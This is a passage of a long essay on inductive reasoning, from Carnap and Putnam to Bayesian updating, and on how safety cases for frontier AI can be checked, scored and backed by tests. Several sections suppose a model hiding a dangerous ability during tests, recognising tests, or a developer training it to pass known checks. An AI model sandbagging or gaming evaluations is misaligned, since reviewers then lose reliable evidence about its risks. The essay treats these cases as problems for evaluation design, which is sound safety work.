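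Carnap wanted "effective procedures" for these calculations, meaning fixed rules that reach a result in a finite number of steps. He had them for simple languages, which describe the properties of things but not the relations between them. He also admitted that nothing in the definition itself justified his choice of weights, and that only its consequences could.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

In *'Degree of confirmation' and inductive logic*, first published in 1963, Putnam argued that no definition of degree of confirmation could match what a reasonably good human judge of evidence might achieve. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, presents the argument as a conflict between two requirements. For a method that predicts the next symbol in a sequence of 0s and 1s, they are:

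1. If the sequence follows a pattern that a program could generate, the method eventually learns to predict it.
2. The method is computable, meaning that a program could work out each of its predictions in a finite number of steps.

Putnam proved that no method of induction can both learn every computable pattern and be computable itself. Both requirements seem modest, because scientists can learn computable patterns and a method that nobody can carry out is hardly a method.

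One method predicts whichever symbol has been more common so far, or 1 on a tie. Someone can defeat it by running it at each step and writing down the opposite of its prediction.

| Step | Sequence so far | Prediction | Next symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (empty, so a tie) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 1 (a tie) | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |

The counts are equal again after every second symbol, so the same pattern repeats forever. The method is wrong at every step, even though the sequence is simple enough for a child to continue.

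Adding a rule for alternation does not fix the method. Suppose it now predicts continued alternation whenever the sequence has at least two symbols and has alternated perfectly so far, and otherwise goes by the majority as before. Writing down the opposite of each prediction gives 0, 1, 1, 0, followed by 0, 1, 0, 1 without end. The third symbol breaks the alternation, so the method falls back on the majority rule, and every prediction is still wrong.

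Further patches would not help, because the same construction defeats any computable method. Requirement 2 ensures that the method can be run, so a program can run it and output the opposite of each prediction. The resulting sequence is computable, so the method must learn it under requirement 1, but the method gets every symbol wrong. Methods that give probabilities fail too, because the program can always choose a symbol to which the method gave a probability of one half or less. For example, Carnap's formula never gives the next symbol of an alternating sequence more than an even chance, if the sequence starts with the right symbol. Logicians call such constructions diagonal, after Georg Cantor's proof that no list contains every infinite sequence. Cantor changed the first symbol of the first sequence, the second symbol of the second, and so on down the diagonal.

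Carnap replied that his published methods did not assume that things are ordered. For ordered sequences, he said, he would consider only "laws of finite span", in which the next symbol depends on a fixed number of the symbols just before it. This restriction excludes Putnam's example, a law that the prime-numbered positions are red. Carnap thought no physicist would take such a law seriously, while Putnam thought ordinary scientific methods could establish it.

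Carnap's restriction to laws of finite span blocks the proof. A program can list all the exact laws of finite span and predict with the first one that fits the data. If the sequence obeys such a law, the program will eventually settle on one that predicts it correctly. The sequence that defeats this program is still computable, but it obeys no such law. The method is therefore no longer universal, because it relies on an assumption about which laws could hold.

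Putnam believed that working scientists could escape his argument, because they can accept the first proposed hypothesis that fits the evidence and will find the right pattern if somebody proposes it. He thought Carnap's assumptions implied that science "could in principle be done by a moron (or an electronic computer)", and he found this incredible. Sterkenburg, who builds on work by Kevin Kelly and two colleagues, considers this comparison between scientists and programs unfair. The scientists get their hypotheses from outside the method, and a program given the same hypotheses would do as well. If a program also generates the hypotheses, the whole method is computable and the diagonal construction defeats it. The proof is therefore a reason to favour human reviewers over machines only if people invent hypotheses in a way that no program could imitate, which nobody has shown.

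Putnam also wanted a language rich enough to express the hypotheses of science, so it has to include arithmetic. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that this makes the probabilities harder to compute. In Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir's 1982 framework, every truth of arithmetic has probability 1. A formula of arithmetic that defined all the probabilities would therefore pick out all the truths of arithmetic, and Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can do that. Mercier and colleagues weaken the framework by tying probability to provability instead of truth. Arithmetic can then define the probabilities, but a program still cannot compute them.

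### Solomonoff's universal predictor

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a method that meets Putnam's first requirement in full. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg 2026) begins with its simplest version, which takes a weighted average of the predictions of every computable predictor. Each predictor starts with a positive weight. After each symbol in a sequence, the method multiplies each predictor's weight by the probability it gave to that symbol, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Predictors that do badly soon have little influence. If a computable process generates the sequence, even one that involves chance, the method's probabilities converge on the true ones with probability 1.

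A bound on the panel's loss also holds for every individual sequence. The loss on each prediction is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability given to the symbol that came up, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit and a probability of 1/4 gives a loss of 2. The panel's total loss never exceeds a member's total loss by more than −log₂ of that member's starting weight. If a member started with a weight of 1/1,024, the panel's total loss is at most 10 bits greater than that member's, however long the sequence runs. This is because the panel's probability for a whole sequence is a sum that includes the member's own probability multiplied by its starting weight.

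Putnam's proof shows that no method this good is computable. The difficulty is in assembling the panel, because some programs run forever without producing a prediction, and no general test can identify them all in advance. Leonid Levin made a different version mathematically rigorous by admitting such programs and allowing their probabilities to add up to less than 1. A computer can approximate the resulting probabilities from below, getting steadily closer. But a prediction is a ratio of two of these probabilities, and approximations to the ratio can get worse before they get better. The user can never be sure how close an approximation is. To get a prediction, the user must stop the calculation at some point, and if a program decides when to stop, the whole method is computable and Putnam's proof applies again.

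Solomonoff still thought his method could serve as a "gold standard" for practical ones to approximate. Sterkenburg doubts that this gives designers much guidance, because the method has infinitely many versions, depending on the choice of universal programming language, and *any* computable method counts as an approximation to one of them. He thinks designers should instead ask what their method assumes and where those assumptions hold. That seems the better question for a safety check too, since a reviewer can investigate an assumption about language models but cannot measure how far a check is from an ideal that nobody can compute.

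### The no-free-lunch theorems

In the 1990s David Wolpert proved that, averaged over every possible rule connecting inputs to outputs, all machine learning methods do equally well on cases they haven't seen. The sequences above can illustrate a simple version. There are eight sequences of three symbols, so a method that predicts every symbol in them makes 24 predictions. Half of the sequences that share a given beginning continue with 0 and half with 1, so every method gets 12 predictions right, whether it predicts the symbol that has been more common so far or the one that has been less common.

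This average gives every sequence equal weight, which Carnap rejected because it prevents learning. Equal weighting assumes that the past is no guide to the future, so it's unsurprising that no way of using the past beats any other. People who think the world is more orderly have no reason to accept the average, though Norton would add that their method then depends on a factual assumption about the world's orderliness.

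Other versions avoid the averaging and show that every learning method fails in some situations where another method would succeed. Sterkenburg notes that a precise statement of such a result has to specify the learning problem and the standard of success, and that a single method can meet a weak enough standard everywhere.

### The Bayesian reply

Many philosophers accept these results and still think that one rule of induction is universal. Bayes's rule calculates the new probability of a hypothesis *H* after evidence *E*:

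P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) × P(*H*) / P(*E*)

Under Bayes' rule, the new probability of a hypothesis is its old probability multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. On the Bayesian view, the same rule applies to bismuth, wax and language models, and only the starting probabilities, or priors, depend on the subject. Sterkenburg calls a position of this kind the "Bayesian establishment view". It requires people to hold coherent degrees of belief and to update them by the rule, but it leaves the priors open. Colin Howson, one of its defenders, held that the priors contain a person's assumptions about how the future resembles the past, and that no prior can cover everything that might be true.

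The reply has practical merit, because reviewers who use Bayes's rule have to state their assumptions, and the calculation is then a fixed procedure that anyone can repeat. Norton still rejects the Bayesian approach along with the other formal theories, and objects that the priors decide the result.

The three-task example supports his claim. Suppose someone gives a weight of 1/20 to each of the two uniform records (all failures or no failures) and 3/20 to each of the six mixed ones. After two failures, the probability of a third is 1/4, compared with 3/4 under Carnap's weights and 1/2 under equal weights. Bayes's rule permits all three results, even though someone with the new weights treats a run of failures as a reason to expect success.

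Bayesians usually answer that people with different priors come to agree as evidence accumulates, but that happens only if the competing hypotheses predict different evidence. A model that lacks an ability and a model that perfectly conceals it would both fail all hundred tasks. Suppose one reviewer initially thinks inability nine times as likely as concealment, and another thinks the two equally likely. The tests change neither ratio, and a thousand more failures wouldn't either. The reviewers need a different kind of test, such as extra training that might bring out a hidden ability, and someone has to know enough about models to suggest it.

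Norton has also argued that every non-trivial calculus of induction is incomplete. A complete calculus would contain all the facts about what supports what in its domain. Suppose those facts were derived from the logical relations between statements alone. These relations are the same for every basic possibility, so the calculus must give each one equal support. If the possibilities are "the model can do the task" and "the model cannot", each gets 1/2. But someone might divide the first into "can, and tries in tests" and "can, but holds back". Each of the three possibilities then gets 1/3, so support for "cannot" has dropped although nobody has learned anything. To prevent this, someone has to say how to divide or weight the possibilities, and that information must come from outside the calculus.

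Carnap's system has this weakness. His general formula for the next case is (*f* + *w*)/(*n* + *k*), where *k* is the number of kinds of thing the language can distinguish and *w* is the number of those kinds that count as failures. A language with one basic property has *k* = 2 and *w* = 1, which gives the 99% above. A language with ten basic properties has *k* = 1,024 and *w* = 512, so the same hundred failures give 612/1,124, or about 54%, even though the nine extra properties may have nothing to do with the tasks. Carnap thought that support *should* depend on such logical features of a property, but a dependence this large is hard to defend.

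A Bayesian can accept the incompleteness and point out that deductive logic doesn't supply its own premises either. But a deduction can be valid even if its premises are false, whereas the strength of an induction depends on the priors. Even so, when reviewing a safety case, both the Bayesian and the critic would let a program check the updating and expect a person to defend the starting probabilities with facts about the model and its tests.

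### What the theorems leave open

These proofs concern methods that must succeed in every possible world, or at least every computable one, whereas a safety case has stated premises about a single domain. A fixed method does work for some narrow questions.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* gives the example of finding out whether all ravens are black. The method is to answer "yes" until a raven of another colour turns up, and "no" from then on. Whatever ravens turn up, this method eventually settles on the right answer. But if all ravens are black, the observer can never be certain that the next raven will be black. A developer who declares a model harmless until it causes harm is following the same method, and will also eventually settle on the right answer. A safety reviewer needs a low chance of error *before* release, and only facts about the domain can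 provide that. Putnam's proof does not rule out such facts.

The diagonal construction seldom has a practical counterpart. The majority method was wrong at every step because somebody ran it first and wrote down the opposite of each prediction. Rain and the melting point of bismuth don't depend on what anyone predicts, so a simple method can have an excellent record on such subjects even though some computable sequence would defeat it.

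AI systems can be an exception if the model or its developer can work out what the check will look for, can change the results accordingly, and has some reason or tendency to do so. A model that recognises a test may meet only the first condition. A developer who knows the tasks and the pass mark can meet all three without any scheming by the model, for instance by training it to pass the known test.

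Secrecy and chance can make a check harder to anticipate. If the majority method had tossed a coin that the builder couldn't see, it would have been right about half the time. An inspector could draw test tasks at random after the developer has finished training, and the procedure would still be fixed if the draw counts as part of its input. This would stop a developer from preparing the model for particular tasks, but it would not help if the model could tell whenever it was being tested. Keeping the pool of tasks secret would also prevent outsiders from examining the tasks, and openness to such examination is one of the main attractions of a fixed procedure.

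## What a machine can check in a safety case

Given premises and a conclusion in a simple logical language, a computer program can determine whether the conclusion follows, and anyone who reruns it will get the same answer. This is much easier than learning every pattern that evidence might contain, which no program can do. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a way for safety cases to take advantage of such checks. It asks writers to make every reasoning step deductive, so that all the doubt lies in the evidence and the stated premises. Writers and reviewers then search for defeaters, or reasons to doubt the case, until none remains that could change the decision.

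### Making every step deductive

Few safety cases look like this today. Many of their steps are inductive, and in 2020 Bloomfield and Rushby recommended steps that are "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), they take the stricter view that if narrow claims only suggest a broader one, either the step is fallacious or a claim is missing, and the gap may hide a safety flaw.

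They call the missing claim a side-claim. Suppose a developer wants the total chance of a catastrophe to stay below one in 50,000. It lists ten ways a catastrophe could happen and shows that each has a chance of at most one in 100,000. The total could still be too high, because the ten together could reach one in 10,000. The list could also omit an eleventh way. Goemans and colleagues' template covers both problems with a side-claim that the breakdown of risks is adequate, meaning that it includes every major kind of risk and that the risks are acceptable in total. Adding this side-claim to the premises makes the step deductive, and a reviewer who doubts the step knows what to ask about.

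Norton has remarked that his theory grew out of a similar exercise, recasting inductions as deductions with suppressed premises. His theory and Assurance 2.0 both call for people to find and check the fact behind an inference, but they differ over how strong that fact has to be. Marie Curie's inference about radium chloride needed only a fact about how crystalline substances *generally* behave. A deductive version would need either the claim that they *always* behave that way, which is false, or the premise that radium chloride has no second form. Curie could have supported that premise only by induction, from what chemists knew about similar salts.

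Any step becomes deductive if the writer adds the premise "if the evidence is as described, the conclusion is true". A program will then accept the step, however bad it is. The deductive form therefore has little value in itself, but it helps when the new premise is easier to investigate than the original step. For example, "this list of risks is complete" is easier to investigate than the inference from "each of these ten risks is small" to "the whole system is safe".

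Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a case will contain inductive steps while the system is still under development. They suggest filling each gap with a placeholder side-claim to the effect that something is missing. Because no evidence supports the placeholder, it remains in the diagram as a reminder that the step is unfinished.

### Checking the four-line argument

Read strictly, the argument about the hundred test tasks is already deductive. A program can check it using three statements, each true or false: the model can cause the harm, it can do at least one of the tasks, and it succeeded at least once in testing. Lines 1 to 3 rule out seven of the eight combinations of true and false. In the remaining one, all three statements are false, so line 4 follows.

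A program can also show what each line contributes. Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* (2015) describes Rushby's suggestion that evaluators remove an assumption and see how the proof fails. Doing this to the four-line argument gives the following results.

| Line removed | Combinations left | How the model could still cause the harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | It could not |
| Line 1 (it failed every task) | 4 | It can do a task, and did one in testing |
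| Line 2 (the tasks cover what the harm requires) | 2 | It cannot do any of the tasks, but the harm does not require them |
| Line 3 (elicitation was good enough) | 3 | It can do a task, but never succeeded in testing |

The table is a useful guide for a reviewer, but the calculation gives no evidence about whether these situations are real. The program takes lines 2 and 3 as given, so a reviewer who doubts that the tasks cover what the harm requires, or that elicitation was good enough, needs evidence from outside the program.

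Patrick Graydon, a safety researcher who later joined NASA, gives an example of a fault that this kind of check will miss. Banks are next to rivers, and the Desert Bank is a bank, so the Desert Bank is next to a river. Graydon wrote this argument in the programming language Prolog, which derived the conclusion even though any human reader can see that "bank" changes meaning between the premises.

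The word "can" could cause the same trouble in the four-line argument. In line 2, "the model can do a task" has to mean that it can do so with any help an attacker might give it, but the testers' evidence for line 3 is about what it can do with their own tools and budget. If the developer uses one symbol for both meanings, the program passes the argument. Somebody has to notice the two meanings and give each its own symbol before the program can reject the argument for missing a step between the harm and the test results.

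### From what testers measured to what it means

Assurance 2.0 has a rule that makes such slips easier to notice. Bloomfield and Rushby ask writers to separate a claim about "something measured", such as the tests run and their results, from the claim about "something useful" that they want to infer from it. A further step, with its own justification, must connect the two.

They illustrate the point with a story from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to put extra armour on its planes, and it had counts of bullet holes only from planes that had returned from combat. The fuselage had 1.73 holes per square foot, the fuel system 1.55 and the engine 1.11. The statistician Abraham Wald advised armouring the areas with the fewest holes, rather than the fuselage, as the counts seemed to suggest. A plane could evidently take many hits to the fuselage and still get home,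 whereas planes with as many hits to the engine had not returned to be counted.

The damage counts were correct, but the inference from damage to survival was wrong, and no program would have found the mistake by checking the logic. Someone who had to write down the connecting premise, that returning planes were damaged in the same places as lost planes, might have found it quickly.

The rule also encourages precision about the tests. In a 2020 example, Bloomfield and Rushby consider a report that a system "passed N tests". Nearly any system will eventually pass N tests if nobody counts the failures, so they change the claim to N successes in a row and no failures at all. Line 1 of the four-line argument should similarly specify the number of attempts at each task and the budget for each attempt, because a developer could get a model to fail all 100 tasks by allowing it only one short attempt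 at each.

### What the tools detect

People have wanted software to check safety arguments since at least 1992. Graydon found the idea in a description of an early editing tool from that year, whose author expected that writing statements formally would let software detect inconsistencies.

Clarissa/ASCE, the tool for Assurance 2.0, first checks a case's structure. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, a case must form one connected diagram with a single claim at the top, and each branch must end in evidence, a declared assumption, a separate case or a doubt that the developer has openly accepted. The tool also restricts writers to five kinds of step: splitting a claim into parts, making a vague claim precise, replacing a claim about one thing with a claim about another, calculating a result, and bringing in evidence. These restrictions prevent many common errors. But this check does not interpret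 the claims, which are in ordinary English, and the tool treats every step as sound until a person objects to it.

Murugesan, Wong and colleagues extended the tool to check some of the content too, as they describe in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024). They did this work for a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, and used ArduCopter, an open-source autopilot for drones, as a test case. The writer of the safety case breaks each statement into an object, a property and an environment. In "the ArduCopter software is fit for purpose in its intended environment", the object is the software, the property is fitness for purpose and the environment is the intended one. A language model can suggest how to break up the statements, though the researchers describe this feature as limited so far.

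The tool then translates the whole case into a logic program. Evidence becomes facts, reasoning steps become rules, and the claim at the top becomes a query. A reasoning system called s(CASP) tries to derive the query from the facts and rules. If it fails, the user can run the opposite query and get a readable explanation of why, such as a list of unresolved defeaters.

Murugesan and colleagues also wrote rules for several other kinds of fault.

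| Check | Fault | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Two claims cannot both be true | The same software has "no vulnerabilities" and "residual security risks" |
| Adequacy | A claim lacks support that a rule requires | The developer claims that testing meets the aviation standard, but has no evidence of test coverage |
| Completeness | One item lacks a property that all items of its type should have | Every assessment should be finished, but the security assessment is not |
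| Use of templates | A writer misapplies a ready-made argument, or combines two that conflict | One case uses test requirements from two different levels of aircraft safety |

Circular reasoning is a fault in an argument's structure, so a program can find it by checking whether a claim appears among its own supports. Stale evidence is harder to detect. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a developer who validated a test oracle, the means of deciding whether each test result is correct, on the previous version of a system. If the requirements have changed since then, that validation is no evidence that the oracle works for the changed ones, but the argument's structure would not reveal this.

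If AI developers recorded objects and environments, a program could catch some of these cases. A developer could enter the exact model version as the object and the testing budget as part of the environment. A rule could then reject a claim about one version that rests on tests of another, or a claim about attackers with unlimited budgets that rests on tests with a token cap like AISI's. But the second check would work only if somebody had thought the cap important enough to record.

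Murugesan and colleagues report positive feedback from people who write and evaluate cases for aircraft and nuclear reactors. They note that rules about adequacy require a deeper understanding of the domain, though once a team has written them, it can rerun them on every later version of a case. Teams in aviation can base such rules on long-standing standards, but Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that frontier AI has no counterpart to the standards for car electronics or aircraft software, which set out how much rigour each level of risk requires. A program could check that a developer had supplied everything on a list of evidence for good elicitation, but someone would first have to decide what belongs on the list.

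### Recording and resolving defeaters

Clarissa/ASCE lets a reviewer attach a doubt, called a defeater, to any part of a case, and a program works out the consequences. Suppose a reviewer attaches "the token limit may have hidden the ability" to line 3 of the four-line argument. The program marks line 3, and therefore line 4, as unsupported. The developer then repeats the tests with a far higher limit. If the model still fails every task, the developer can use this result to refute the defeater, and the program restores both lines. If the model succeeds at any task, the defeater stands, and the developer has to change the argument or the system. Bloomfield and Rushby also let developers accept a defeater as a "residual doubt" if they judge it too small to matter.

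The program does not mark line 4 as *false*, even if the developer confirms the defeater. Poor elicitation removes a reason to think the model is harmless, but the model may still be harmless. Concluding that the model is dangerous would be denying the antecedent, the fallacy of arguing from "if elicitation was good, the model is harmless" and "elicitation was not good" to "the model is not harmless".

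Writers can also start from the claim that the system is *unsafe* and try to refute every reason for believing it. Bloomfield and Rushby trace this method to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that people could establish a scientific theory by eliminating the reasons it might be false. Alternatively, a separate team can write a "countercase" for the opposite conclusion. That team has the easier job because it needs only one strong defeater.

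The search for defeaters needs a stopping point, and Bloomfield and Rushby borrow one from the theory of knowledge. They call a case indefeasible when people have considered all credible doubts so thoroughly that they are confident no remaining doubt would change the decision. No program can determine whether a developer has met this demanding standard. A diagram might have no open defeaters because the case is well supported, or because the reviewers missed something.

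Developers might also fill the record with weak objections that they can easily answer. *Defeater Cards* (2026) lists "confidence-inflating" defeaters among the problems that undermine reviews. It recommends that reviewers record why they raised or dismissed each defeater, and what they assumed, so that others can check the reasoning. A program could enforce this by keeping each defeater open until someone entered the reason, but it could not distinguish a good reason from a poor one.

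Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to the cyber template and concluded that people from outside the company must help search for defeaters, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. They suggest ranking defeaters by how much damage each would do to the argument, how likely it is to hold up, and how much work it would take to resolve. *CoDefeater* (2024) explores whether language models can help find new ones. Assurance 2.0 also includes confidence scores, but Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, still treat indefeasibility and the examination of doubts as the main criteria.

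### Arguments that allow exceptions

Some people think a safety argument shouldn't look like a proof. They often cite the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose book *The Uses of Argument* offered a model based on how people argue in practice, for instance in court. In Toulmin's terms, the argument about the hundred tasks might go like this. The model failed 100 tasks based on real attacks (the grounds). Models that fail such tasks generally can't carry out the attacks (the warrant), as experience with earlier models suggests (the backing). So this model presumably can't cause the harm (the claim, with "presumably" as its qualifier), unless it was holding back or the testers used poor prompts (the rebuttal).

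The step is inductive because the warrant contains "generally". Toulmin thought the standards for a good warrant vary by field, a view close to Norton's.

This style of argument is attractive to AI developers because they can defend what they assert. Many testers could argue that their elicitation is usually good enough to reveal a dangerous ability, but few would claim that it always is. A developer required to argue deductively may have to assert a premise that nobody could establish.

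Bloomfield and Rushby know that their approach is out of fashion among people who study informal argument. Its name, "natural language deductivism", began as a term of abuse, and they say they adopt it "with pride". They require premises to be only "reasonable or plausible", and they regard the conclusion as no more certain than the premises. On this reading, the two sides disagree less than they seem to, because both allow for uncertainty. Toulmin would express it with the word "presumably", whereas in Assurance 2.0 it appears as doubt about line 3.

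The two forms still differ in practice when there is an exception that nobody has thought of. Suppose the AI model failed the tasks because of a fault in the testing software. A developer who used Toulmin's model and listed only poor prompts and holding back as exceptions has said nothing false. A developer who asserted line 3 in its strict form has made a false claim, because line 3 rules out every way testing could have missed the ability. The deductive form therefore makes the developer answerable for more. That seems right when a mistake could do great harm, as long as reviewers do not assume that the strict premise has been proved.

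Formal and informal arguments can also be combined. Graydon describes a method by Haley and colleagues for checking whether a system meets its security requirements. The outer argument is a formal proof, and an informal inner argument in Toulmin's style supports each of its premises. One premise in their example is that anyone with valid credentials works in human resources. Its grounds are that only human resources staff receive valid credentials, its warrant is that honest administrators hand them over in person, and its rebuttal is that a staff member might be dishonest. Some of the companies that worked with Haley and colleagues saw no use for the outer proof and wanted to go straight to the inner arguments.

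### Whether formal checking solves a real problem

Graydon had the same doubt about the whole field. He found twenty papers that proposed making safety or security arguments formal, and he judged that none had substantial evidence of any benefit or of a problem for formal methods to solve.

The best evidence about actual mistakes came from a review of three real safety arguments by William Greenwell and colleagues. They found 45 fallacies of seven kinds, including 16 cases of using the wrong reasons, 10 of ambiguous language, 5 of leaving out key evidence and 4 of hasty generalisation. Graydon points out that none of the seven kinds is strictly a formal fallacy. A program could prevent someone from drawing a conclusion that doesn't follow from a set of symbols, but not from asserting a bad rule. For example, it would accept a developer's rule that software will meet its deadlines if someone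 has reviewed the code and run the tests.

Graydon also thinks that rewording an induction as a deduction gains little. In most safety cases, developers argue that the search for hazards was adequate and that they have dealt with every hazard found, so all hazards are under control. The argument becomes deductive if the first premise is instead that the search found *all* the hazards. But he says this "would merely relocate the unavoidable induction", because someone still has to infer that the search found everything.

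An example in Assurance 2.0 seems to support him. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss the same side-claim, that the developer has identified all the hazards, and suggest backing it with evidence that the developer diligently applied a well-accepted method. Even a diligent search by a good method can miss a hazard, so the argument still contains an inductive step, now from the evidence to the side-claim rather than within the reasoning.

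A defender of Assurance 2.0 could reply that it is meant to gather the doubtful premises in one place, so that a reviewer knows where to find the induction and can ask how often the method has missed hazards before. But this supports a discipline for writers more than it supports software, since a careful writer could separate those premises with pen and paper.

Rushby argues that expert reviewers are scarce, and that if software checks the parts of a case that can be put in formal terms, they can spend their time on the rest. Graydon doubts that the work divides so neatly. A premise about how long a program takes to run may look fine by itself, yet rest on the false assumption that nothing interrupts the program. To tell whether that matters, reviewers have to see how the argument uses the premise, so they still have to read the formal part. Formal notation would also exclude managers, mechanical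 engineers and others who need to understand the case but have not studied logic.

Later tools address some of these objections. Clarissa/ASCE keeps its claims in ordinary English, so people without training in logic can still read them. Murugesan and colleagues' rules also check more than form. A rule about adequacy could catch missing key evidence, one of the faults in the three real arguments, if someone had written down which evidence was key. The 16 cases of wrong reasons would be much harder to catch, because a program would need a definition of what makes a reason appropriate.

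Relying on human reviewers alone is not safe. In Greenwell's review, each of the two reviewers overlooked fallacies that the other flagged. This does not show that a program would have done better, because the fallacies were not of the kind that programs find. Graydon proposed experiments that would settle the matter more directly. In one, some volunteers would look for both formal and informal faults while others looked only for informal ones, and the researchers would compare the time taken and count the formal faults that people missed. Positive feedback from users is encouraging, but it cannot replace such a comparison. Graydon credits Rushby with saying openly that the benefits of formal checking were a hypothesis that needed testing.

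### Proving things about the AI system itself

All of these tools check arguments about a system. Bloomfield and Rushby, who designed Assurance 2.0, write that justified confidence also requires a near-complete understanding of how the system works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with them. Aircraft makers can aim for that, but nobody understands a frontier model that well.

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed seeking mathematical proofs about what an AI system will do, an approach they call "guaranteed safe AI". Goemans and colleagues quote the proposal's aim of "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees". The proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states, in the same mathematical terms, which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system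 will meet the specification if the world behaves as the model describes. Other people can check the proof, and it may also give an upper limit on the chance of failure.

Suppose an AI system controls a pump that fills a water tank. In the world model, the water level rises by at most 2 centimetres per second while the pump runs, and the pump takes at most 3 seconds to stop. The specification is that the water never goes above 100 centimetres. If the system always orders a stop when the water reaches 90 centimetres, the level can rise by at most another 6 centimetres, to 96. This proof covers every situation that the world model allows, including those that nobody has tested.

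However, the tank could still overflow if rainwater were leaking into it, and the proof would be just as valid. The computer scientist Cliff Jones, whom Bloomfield and Rushby quote, observed that the most anyone can prove is that a program satisfies a formal specification. We can't use mathematics to determine whether the specification "actually does something useful" or whether the world model matches the world. In Norton's terms, such a proof replaces many small inductions about the system's behaviour with a large one about the world.

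Supporters of guaranteed safe AI answer that a world model does not have to be complete or exact. It can overestimate the danger, as the figure of 2 centimetres per second does if the water usually rises more slowly. It can also include several possibilities when nobody knows which is right. People can inspect a world model and a specification far more easily than the billions of numbers inside a neural network. While the system runs, a monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a safe backup if they differ.

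These answers are convincing for the tank, where a monitor would detect water rising while the pump was off and might open a drain in time. They are less convincing for the harm in the four-line argument. A specification would have to define mathematically what counts as helping someone attack critical infrastructure, even though the same explanation of a software flaw can help an attacker exploit it or a defender repair it. The world model would have to cover what people do with the explanation. A backup would be of little use once an attacker had read the answer.

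An error in the world model can easily matter more than the precision of the proof. If the proof limits the chance of harm to one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the world model is wrong in a way that matters, the overall chance of harm could be slightly over 1%. The developer would have to investigate the world model to reduce that risk, since a tighter proof would make almost no difference.

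A more limited approach is to prove things only about simple safeguards around an AI system. Goemans and colleagues mention work by Bloomfield and Rushby in which simpler systems oversee the AI. In the tank example, a separate switch could cut the pump at 90 centimetres whatever the AI orders. The proof would then depend on the switch, and nobody would have to understand the AI. Such a switch is harder to find for a model that writes text and code, because no simple rule separates dangerous answers from harmless ones.

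In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby treat a proof that a piece of code meets its specification as one item of evidence in a larger case, along with claims about the tools that produced it and why people should trust them. The safety case for the tank would still need a separate claim that no other water can get in, and someone would have to inspect the pipes to check it.

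## Putting numbers on confidence

An inspector who finds no leak in the tank's pipes will be confident, but not certain, that no other water can get in. If reviewers could express their confidence in each such claim as a probability, a program could combine the probabilities into one figure for the whole safety case. A regulator could then accept any case that scored above a set level, say 95%, and the final decision would follow a fixed procedure.

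Numbers are attractive because people understand words differently. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, before which officials took the assessment that the plan had a "fair chance" to mean different things. But numbers can also mislead. They also mention the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk, while engineers were seriously worried about how the seals would behave in the cold.

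Risk and confidence are different numbers. Barrett and colleagues compare a safety claim to a weather forecast. If a forecaster predicts sun, and such forecasts have been right 19 times out of 20, people can have 95% confidence in the forecast. Similarly, a developer may claim that the chance of a catastrophe is at most one in a million, and reviewers may be 95% confident in the argument for that claim. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for the overall risk *R*:

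*R* = *P* × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − *P*) × (risk if it is wrong)

Here *P* is the confidence in the argument. If the risk would be one in a hundred with a wrong argument, 95% confidence gives an overall risk of about one in 2,000. Nearly all of that risk comes from the chance that the argument is wrong, as with a proof based on a doubtful world model. Reviewers would need 99.99% confidence to get the overall risk down to two in a million.

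### What a hundred failures can show

Tests are the most promising source of numbers, because statistics can turn a test result into an upper bound on how often the model would succeed. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks and fails them all. Assuming the attempts are independent and the model has the same chance *p* of succeeding at each task, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)^100. If *p* were 3%, that probability would be just under 5%, so the 95% upper bound on *p* is about 3%. When every attempt fails, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives approximately this bound.

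The 95% means that testers who always calculate the bound this way will set it too low at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this model's success rate is below 3%, which would also depend on what the testers believed beforehand.

A 3% bound only weakly supports the claim that the model cannot cause the harm. If the true rate were just under 3%, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers would need about 30,000 attempts with no successes to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

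Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued in 1993 that testing alone cannot establish the reliability demanded of the most critical software, such as flight controls. The usual target was less than one failure in a billion hours. By the same arithmetic, testers would need about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years on one machine. Littlewood and Strigini also pointed out that, with no other evidence, a program that has run for some time without failing has only about an even chance of running as long again. Carnap's formula gives nearly the same answer for the hundred tasks. A model that has failed 100 in a row has a 101/201 chance, or about 50%, of failing the next 100.

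Other evidence can improve on this. Bloomfield and Rushby cite later work by Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo, who combine test results with a prior belief that the software has no faults at all. Suppose a reviewer was 90% sure before testing that the model completely lacks the ability. After 100 failures, the reviewer can be at least 97% confident that the model will fail the next 100 tasks, whatever its success rate would be if it does have the ability. But the reviewer is still guaranteed only 90% confidence that the model will *never* succeed, because the failures are little evidence against a success rate very close to zero. The reviewer also needs a reason for the initial 90%, which has to come from knowledge of the model.

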